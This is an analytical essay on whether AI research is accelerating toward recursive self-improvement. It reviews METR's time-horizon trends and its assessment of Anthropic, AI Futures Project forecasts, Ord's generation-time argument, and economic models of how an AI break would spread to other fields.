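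Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the fit of their S-curve with that of METR's exponential isn't fair, because they fitted their curve to minutes, while METR fitted its own to the logarithm of minutes. The S-curve typically misses a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, against about 18 for the exponential. But squaring errors in minutes makes a 10% miss on a model with a 170-minute horizon count 10,000 times as much as a 10% miss on one with a 1.7-minute horizon, so the latest handful of models almost determines the S-curve. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

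The simple S-curve soon failed. Its ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, which fell between April and August 2025. The leading models' horizons on the old version of METR's test rose from 94 to 138 minutes between those months, so the ceiling is between three and four and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which the fit left out, had already reached 4.8 hours on that version. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the preprint came out. The new tasks lengthened some horizons, but even raising the ceiling by 55%, the amount they added to GPT-5's horizon, would leave it well below 12 hours.

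Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, which has lasted longer. It treats a model's horizon as a product:

horizon ∝ base ability × (1 + c × reasoning ability)

Here c is a constant, and each ability follows its own S-curve. The estimated midpoints are November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless someone finds another advance as large as reasoning.

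This forecast can be tested by a fairly definite date. In June 2026 both S-curves are at or past their midpoints, so each factor can at most double again, and the horizon can't quite quadruple. Under METR's trend since 2023, the horizon doubles every 131 days and so quadruples in less than nine months. If that trend continues, the horizon will exceed the two-part model's maximum by about the end of February 2027. The November measurements are already some evidence against a plateau, but they come only a few months after the predicted slowdown.

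METR rejects an S-curve because it sees no sign of slowing and because a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. This difficulty is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't make exponential growth more likely to last. Ge and colleagues aimed only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

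### From more code to faster research

A steeper curve does not reveal what steepened it, so researchers have also tried to measure directly how much AI speeds up AI research. The simplest figure is the amount of code people produce. In a July note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold increase would mean. Its formula is

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is now the share of working time that researchers spend on coding, and U is the increase in their output. If coding takes half their time, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. If it takes 30%, output rises only 1.9 times.

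The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job, which makes its estimate conservative. But it also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of thinking, which raises the estimate. If the other half of the work must still be done at the old speed, eight times faster coding raises output only 1.8 times, though the gain is far below eightfold in both cases.

Surveying employees is no more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report and criticised its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to judge the gains from using AI accurately.

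Even an accurate figure for productivity would not show how much faster AI itself improves, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress through researcher productivity would take about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues instead that making researchers 40 times faster would far more than double the pace. Assuming that progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would speed it up by about 30% if a 40-fold gain only doubles it, and by considerably more if Redwood Research is right.

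OpenAI has published similar figures. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than either. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, also tracks the company's models on a version of Epoch's index. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

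### A doubling at Anthropic

The most direct outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

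This is the second acceleration that a design loop requires, and it comes at the right time. The baseline begins in 2024, so most of it already includes the reasoning models that caused the earlier break. The result depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. He considers that reading untenable once the unreleased models are added, which also raises the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 times.

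Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

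The share due to AI is the least reliable number, because money and computing were also growing faster. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. More revenue pays for more chips, which would speed up progress even if people did all the research.

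Part of that rise comes from adding companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The sum of a slow field and a fast one accelerates in the same way, even if neither changes its pace. But this doesn't remove the problem for METR's estimate, which concerns Anthropic alone, because a company whose income grows tenfold a year can expand its experiments very quickly. METR's 80% is a judgment about how much of the speed-up would remain without such growth, and the public doesn't have the data to reproduce it.

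### The forecast that followed

METR's assessment changed a well-known forecast within days. The forecast is by the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI. The project's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), converts METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, or about 80% of one doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). The same conversion gives a speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's wider range.

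All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

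They reached similar dates by several routes:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour savings that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
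| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence, and the automation figures also come from Anthropic. The earliest date comes from runs that were very unlikely under Lifland and colleagues' own model. If the true speed-up is 1.3, those are the wrong runs to keep. Also requiring that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May makes the forecast later, because it rules out many of the runs with the fastest growth. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

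They are right that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is a much larger effect than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity. If the speed-up is real, their earlier forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. But most of the evidence comes from one company over one year, and much of it is still secret.

### The case that nothing has accelerated

The technology writer Ramez Naam looked at much of the same public evidence and saw no runaway acceleration. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, but estimates that the design loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (Naam 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). He wrote this in September, before METR's assessment.

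In November, Naam turned to data from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two sets of estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. One set is METR-style lengths extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch's index, and the other is what OpenAI and Google measured on tasks inside their own companies. For the same models, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that on September 1 OpenAI's best models were 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes, while the extrapolation gave nearly 27 hours.

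A model can drop below 80% success at such a short task length and still succeed at almost half of tasks lasting two to four hours, because success falls slowly as real tasks get longer. The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 15% of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible or badly described, a model has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80%. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two.

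A gap in level is not evidence about growth, because a model could be 33 times worse on real tasks than on tests and still improve at the same percentage rate on both. More relevantly, Naam found that OpenAI's real-task length grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That is evidence against a general acceleration, though it covers only one company for four months. It is also consistent with METR's November results, in which models did best where a computer could check the work.

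These findings are compatible. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on tests while messy work at OpenAI improves slowly. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching that level.

### The measurement that would decide it

The most informative number would be how fast AI software becomes more efficient, measured by the fall in the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Growth in the size of training runs doesn't affect this number, but growth in the computing used for experiments does. Companies would therefore have to report both the efficiency gains and the computing used for experiments, for unreleased models as well as public ones. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports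 on the pace of efficiency gains, the share of research that AI performs, and how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

If AI is driving the acceleration, efficiency should keep improving faster even when computing power for experiments grows at its old rate. If extra money is the cause, the pace of progress should follow spending. If Popst is right that the acceleration comes from new methods starting from a low base, the pace should fall back as those methods become expensive to expand.

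A single doubling of the pace would not show that progress keeps accelerating, because a higher but constant rate is only a trend break. The AI Futures Project's figures for the speed-up are 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the speed-up kept growing by the same factor, it would reach about 2.4 by May 2027. A second assessment like METR's, with the evidence published, could show whether it had done so or had stayed at 1.7.

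## How fast a design loop can run

Even if AI keeps speeding up AI research, every round of the design loop takes time. Developers must find an improvement, build it into a new system and train that system before it can work on its successor. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He argues that growth can reach a mathematical singularity only if generation times fall rapidly towards zero, however large the improvements are.

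### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

Most models of the loop use a continuous equation, dA/dt = f(A), where A is capability and f(A) is the speed at which it grows. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, growth ends in a mathematical singularity. When f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1. When f(A) is A log A, the total is infinite, so there is no singularity. Ord thinks A log A is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more as their number grows, because they learn from one another.

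In a continuous equation, every improvement feeds back instantly. Ord compares this feedback to the howl of a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. A delay that short hardly matters, but a round of AI development can take months.

If progress comes in separate rounds, the equation becomes A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n), where A_n is capability after *n* rounds. If f(A) is again A² and A starts at 1, the next values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential, but every value is finite because each round adds a finite amount. If a round takes one unit of time, the continuous equation reaches infinity by the end of the first round, when the version with rounds has only reached 2.

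A loop with separate rounds can therefore reach infinity only by fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite time. If T_n is the generation time of round *n*, Ord proves that a mathematical singularity occurs exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and A_n grows without bound

A design loop can complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time only if its generation times fall quickly enough. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the loop completes about 12,000 rounds in ten years and 270 million in twenty, but the total is finite after any number of years. If they are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into about 1.6 years.

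A fixed minimum time per round rules out a singularity. If no round can take less than three months, at most 40 rounds fit into a decade, and 40 finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each gain is.

A loop without a singularity can still be extremely fast. If capability starts at 2 and is squared every three months, it passes 10⁷⁷ within two years. One of Ord's examples does reach infinity, but its nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to capability. If the unit is a year, the singularity comes after about a century, and ten years before then capability has risen by only about 231. We can therefore infer little about how fast growth will be in any particular decade from whether it has a singularity.

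### Doublings that stop getting shorter

Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's series of shrinking doublings met Ord's condition because nothing stopped the generation time from falling. Suppose instead that each round doubles capability, that the first four rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and that no later round can take less than 3 months:

| Month | Every round takes 24 months | Rounds keep halving | Rounds stop at 3 months |
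|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 120 | 32 | – | 540 million |

From month 45, capability in the last column grows exponentially, doubling four times a year. It increases 16-fold each year, compared with 1.4-fold at the original pace.

Ord expects a minimum like this because some steps can only be sped up so far. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that organises its work) within seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

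He describes a plausible path with four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. When generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, long before any limit on intelligence.

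On a logarithmic chart, the first three phases look like two straight lines joined by an upward bend. The curve doesn't jump, but its growth rate rises and stays higher for as long as the machine-speed phase lasts, so people who expect a smooth curve and people who expect a trend break are both right. The curve's inflection point in the strict sense comes only in the last phase, when growth begins to slow.

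The machine-speed phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round adds the same amount, growth is linear. A low ceiling could also end the process before generation times reach their minimum. Ord warns that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, because research running ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

### How many researchers can work at once

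Automation could multiply the number of researchers, but extra researchers help only if there is useful work they can do in parallel. The economist Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models overlook this limit. If λ, the exponent for duplicated work in Jones's equation, is 0.5, then multiplying the number of researchers by 100 makes progress 10 times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes progress 1,000 times as fast. The equation puts no upper limit on this speedup.

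Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research has similar delays, because each step of a training run has to wait for the one before. More chips can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten a single experiment.

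Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one AI model can share code and results without years of education, so Trammell thinks switching to machine researchers might bring a large one-time gain in coordination. But the copies also share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that many agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

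Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and putting the results together. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them at once. This gives three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard models still hold.
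- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

Jones's equation can illustrate these cases. Take the earlier values λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, hold the number of chips fixed, and let the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grow as A^q, where A is again the efficiency of AI software. The exponent on A is then 1 + 0.6q − 0.5. If the first doubling takes a month, the results are:

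| *q* | Exponent on A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | All doublings within 15 months |
| 0.9 | 1.04 | All doublings within 37 months |
| 0.83 | 1 | One doubling a month |

A small change in *q* more than doubles the time to the singularity, and a slightly larger change removes the singularity altogether. Estimates of the returns to software research, such as Eth and Davidson's, are therefore less decisive than they seem. In Trammell's model, returns below 1 still rule out an explosion with fixed inputs, but returns above 1 no longer guarantee one. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves.

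### Computing power and uneven progress

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If experiments and AI labour can't easily replace each other, a larger AI workforce would soon be waiting for chips. Revenue from better AI could buy more chips and relieve the shortage, but more slowly than a software improvement could spread.

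The paper also explains how a loop might speed up and then stall. Suppose two procedures each account for half the computing cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other procedure costs as much as before. The paper calls such episodes growth spurts and describes them as likely, because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others.

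*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar distinction for research work. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. In older models, enough weak researchers are equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

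If human researchers must do the remaining tasks, they limit the total however cheap AI labour becomes. Total research can be at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks raises research at most sixfold. On 90% of tasks it raises research up to about 370-fold. But capability alone is not enough either, because a fixed amount of AI labour then has to cover more and more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

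Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and one for capability, and both have to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of tasks left to people is shrinking, and gets a return of 3.45. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. In another 37%, only the efficiency return fell short.

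Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, which the sources put between 0.09 and 1.17 a year on the same scale as the 0.92. The lowest estimate, which counts only gains that don't depend on a model's size, would give a return of about 0.1, and the highest would give about 1.4. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could slow the loop, and AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which could speed it up. Its equations are continuous, so it allows infinite growth, which Ord's minimum generation time would prevent.

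### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam estimated in September that the loop is roughly 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, even if AI does all the research. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Smith (2026) summarises Naam's case: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money.

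Naam credits *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for the model behind his chart of the loop's strength. In that model, the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

returns to research × gain in research per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of efficiency

The paper sets the returns to research at 1 because AI software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with Epoch's index and estimates the last number at 6.5. One extra point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

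To estimate the actual gain, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, a figure the paper considers very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger. For the loop to be 5 to 10 times too weak by the same test, each point would have to add only 1.5% to 3%, or a 1.3- to 1.6-fold rise in research effort over the 16 points. The gap between the two estimates therefore depends mainly on how much AI actually helps researchers.

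The 15% threshold is uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call their figures a first draft and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

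An average over 16 points can also hide a loop that is getting stronger, and according to the paper there is ample evidence that each point has recently been adding more to research effort. If research effort doubled over the last five points alone, each of them added about 15%.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic challenges Naam's claim that nothing has accelerated. According to Smith, METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused the speed-up. Smith cautions that the assessment uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

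But even a real acceleration doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If AI had raised research effort 1.7-fold over the same 16 points, matching the speed-up that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's estimate, each point would have added 3.4%. The loop would still be less than a quarter as strong as it needs to be. The shortfall would be smaller if researchers duplicate one another's work, because a 1.7-fold speed-up would then require more than 1.7 times the effort.

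The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also accept that progress has accelerated, but they don't expect an explosion. Smith reports that they found each unit of progress has required more resources than the last, which suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite. He argues, in an essay that Smith quotes, that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. He says that in both fields machines can check results and practise thousands of times. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work.

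His comparison is strongest for well-defined tasks. But a computer can often check a proof without an experiment, while researchers may have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. The same ability could therefore produce slower progress in AI research than in mathematics.

### What to measure

Up to month 45, the path with a three-month minimum is identical to the one that becomes infinite in month 48, so data from those months can't show whether a singularity lies ahead. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or exclude a singularity unless we already know what form the growth takes. The condition for a singularity depends on every later round, and those rounds may be faster or slower than the trend suggests.

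Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose capability grows by 10% in month 1, 20% in month 2 and 30% in month 3. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability never becomes infinite. If capability instead follows a hyperbola, with rates of 10%, 15% and 30% in the same months, it becomes infinite in month 4. Over the first three months, the two patterns differ only in month 2, by five percentage points, which is well within the error of most measures of AI.

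Ord still counts returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as evidence against it. He also wants to know whether the returns are rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later stage in which models learn from tasks that computers can check. If those times stopped falling while research became more automated, that would be evidence that generation times have a minimum.

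Trammell proposes an experiment to test how many researchers can usefully work on one problem. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents will mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that limit can move.

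## Whether a break in AI would spread to other fields

Faster progress in AI does not necessarily speed up technology as a whole. In weather forecasting, AI reduced the computing needed for a forecast far more than it improved the forecast, and most fields involve more slow physical work than forecasting does. Economists who model how a break in AI might spread disagree mainly about how far abundant AI can make up for the work that stays slow.

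### Research fields that feed one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat the economy as a network of research fields that help one another. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour, which can then do more research on software, chips and everything else. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth in this model becomes super-exponential when

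f_Y + f_S/b_S + f_H/b_H + f_A/((1 − a)b_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one area of work, which is production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or research on all other technology (A). Each b measures diminishing returns as the percentage by which research must grow to improve a technology by 1%. Labour's share of output is 1 − a.

A simplified version of the model shows where the terms come from. Suppose AI labour grows by 1% while the number of people stays the same. If AI does a share f_S of software research, that research grows by f_S percent and software improves by f_S/b_S percent. Hardware improves by f_H/b_H percent in the same way. Output rises by f_Y percent because AI does part of the production, and by f_A/((1 − a)b_A) percent because general technology improves, once firms have expanded their factories to match. More output lets firms buy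 more chips, so all four gains add to AI labour. If they total more than 1%, each increase causes a larger one.

Davidson and colleagues use values of about 1 for b_S, 0.2 for b_H and 3.1 for b_A. With labour's share at 60%, the left side of the condition comes to:

| What AI automates | Sum |
|---|---|
| All software research | 1 |
| 20% of hardware research | 1 |
| All production | 1 |
| All other research | 0.54 |
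| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

A fifth of hardware research counts for as much as all of software research because research on chips has been so productive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom and Charles Jones and two colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research grew by about 7%, or 0.2 times as fast. For the American economy as a whole, research had to grow about three times as fast as productivity.

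The figure of 0.2 reflects decades of very fast progress in chips. If density now grew by only 14% a year for the same growth in research, b_H would be 0.5, and AI would have to do half of all hardware research to reach the threshold.

Automating all other research would, by itself, fall well short of raising growth dramatically. In a review of earlier models, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, but might not if only research were automated.

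Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, fitted to recent trends in AI, that reaches a singularity within six years. It assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The 5% matters because software research alone only just reaches the threshold, and hardware supplies most of the 0.33 above it. If b_S is 2, the pessimistic end of Eth and Davidson's range for software, the sum falls to about 0.83 and growth does not explode, although automating 9% of hardware research instead of 5% would lift it back above 1. Ord's argument also rules out the literal infinity if each round of research has a minimum length.

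In this model, even an explosion in AI need not transform every field at once, because its effect on other fields is limited by how much of their work AI can take over. In the simplified version, if AI does 5% of general research, a thousandfold increase in AI labour improves general technology by about 12%. If AI does half of that research, the same increase makes general technology three times as good.

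### When every task is essential

The simplified version multiplies tasks together, so enough AI labour on some tasks can make up for any shortage on the others. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a 2019 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which extra AI labour on some tasks cannot make up for such a shortage.

Clancy measures progress in steps, each a tenfold increase in the energy civilisation can use, and assumes each step takes twice as much inventing as the last. If people do all the inventing and their number doubles every century, each step takes a century. If robots do all the inventing, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots, successive steps take 100 years, 20 years, 4 years and then less than one.

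Now suppose that every task in inventing is essential, and that machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year. People move from those tasks to the ones that are left. With population growth of 0.7%, the human effort on each remaining task grows by 3% a year, so each step takes about 23 years, the time needed for that effort to double. The pace is the same whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%, because people still have to finish their part of every step. Growth keeps accelerating only if automation speeds up or reaches the last task.

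The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the disagreement is about how quickly AI will automate the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, while Clancy's example assumes a steady pace.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on these bottlenecks, which they call weak links. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of output, total output is multiplied by

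(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, as in Tadepalli's formula, is the ease of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes tasks poor substitutes. Software is about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work might account for a third of output, and infinitely productive machines for all of it would raise the total by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5 the second gain would be 50%, and with σ at 0.75 output would more than triple.

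The possible effect of the 5% in the six-year simulation depends on the choice of σ. Suppose that AI does 5% of the tasks in a field and its labour there increases a millionfold. Research in that field doubles if σ is 1, which means that tasks multiply together, but rises by about 2% at most if σ is 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060. But if people always have to do some of the essential tasks, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.

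In both models, general research has to grow about three times as fast as the technology it improves, so ideas get harder to find at about the same rate. The models differ in their treatment of weak links and in whether software and chips have their own feedback loop with better returns. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas and no such loop.

Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence is shaky. They asked ChatGPT which tasks American industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the yearly advantage of machines over people in the private business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast scenario is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come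 earlier than Jones assumes.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses computing as evidence for weak links. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, yet they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. This is good evidence about machines that need instructions, but weaker evidence about AI that can choose the problem itself, since such AI would remove the weak link Jones has in mind.

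### Trials, building sites and launch windows

Some weak links are people, whom better AI or robots might replace. Others are periods of waiting that a better design would not shorten. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. An instant design would have saved less than a week out of eleven months, because most of that time was spent making doses and waiting to see which volunteers fell ill. But eleven months was still very fast for a new vaccine. Governments had paid for factories in advance and companies had overlapped the stages of testing, so a large part of the usual delay came from money and procedure rather than biology.

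A fixed delay limits how quickly products can build on one another more than it limits their number. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight to test. If AI makes design instant, each drug takes eight years instead of twelve. Companies could still test far more drugs at once if they found enough patients and money, and after the first eight years the number of new drugs each year could rise many times over. Better candidates would also increase the number. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and if five in ten did, the same trials would yield five times as many drugs. But a team that needs the results of one drug to design the next can complete only one round every eight years, so in Ord's terms medicine has a much longer generation time than AI.

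Construction has similar delays. If a power station takes one year to design and five to build, software that designed it instantly would shorten the project by a sixth. Robots might shorten the other five years, but firms would first have to build the robots. Some experiments also require long construction. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008.

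In space travel, some of the waiting comes from the motion of the planets. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient launch about once every 26 months, so engineers who want to study one landing before they design the next get four or five attempts in a decade. Voyager 2 took 12 years to reach Neptune. AI might help make launches much cheaper without bringing back results from the outer planets much sooner. The break would then have reached space travel if progress is measured by launch cost, but not if it is measured by how long results take.

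### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the best-known forecast of a broad break, which is that AI will more likely than not bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that this would require total research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the decade. A rough check gives a similar figure of about 500-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so it would be about 50 times larger after a normal century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time would take ten times as much effort again.

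MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI's research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing just as AI matches human researchers, and no software feedback loop accelerates progress. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold over the decade. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the projected increase is still about a thousand times larger.

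The comparison with human research is somewhat uneven because the figure for AI includes better software and more computing power, while the figure for people leaves out the better tools they get each year. The forecast also leaves out Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Even with that limit, he writes in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

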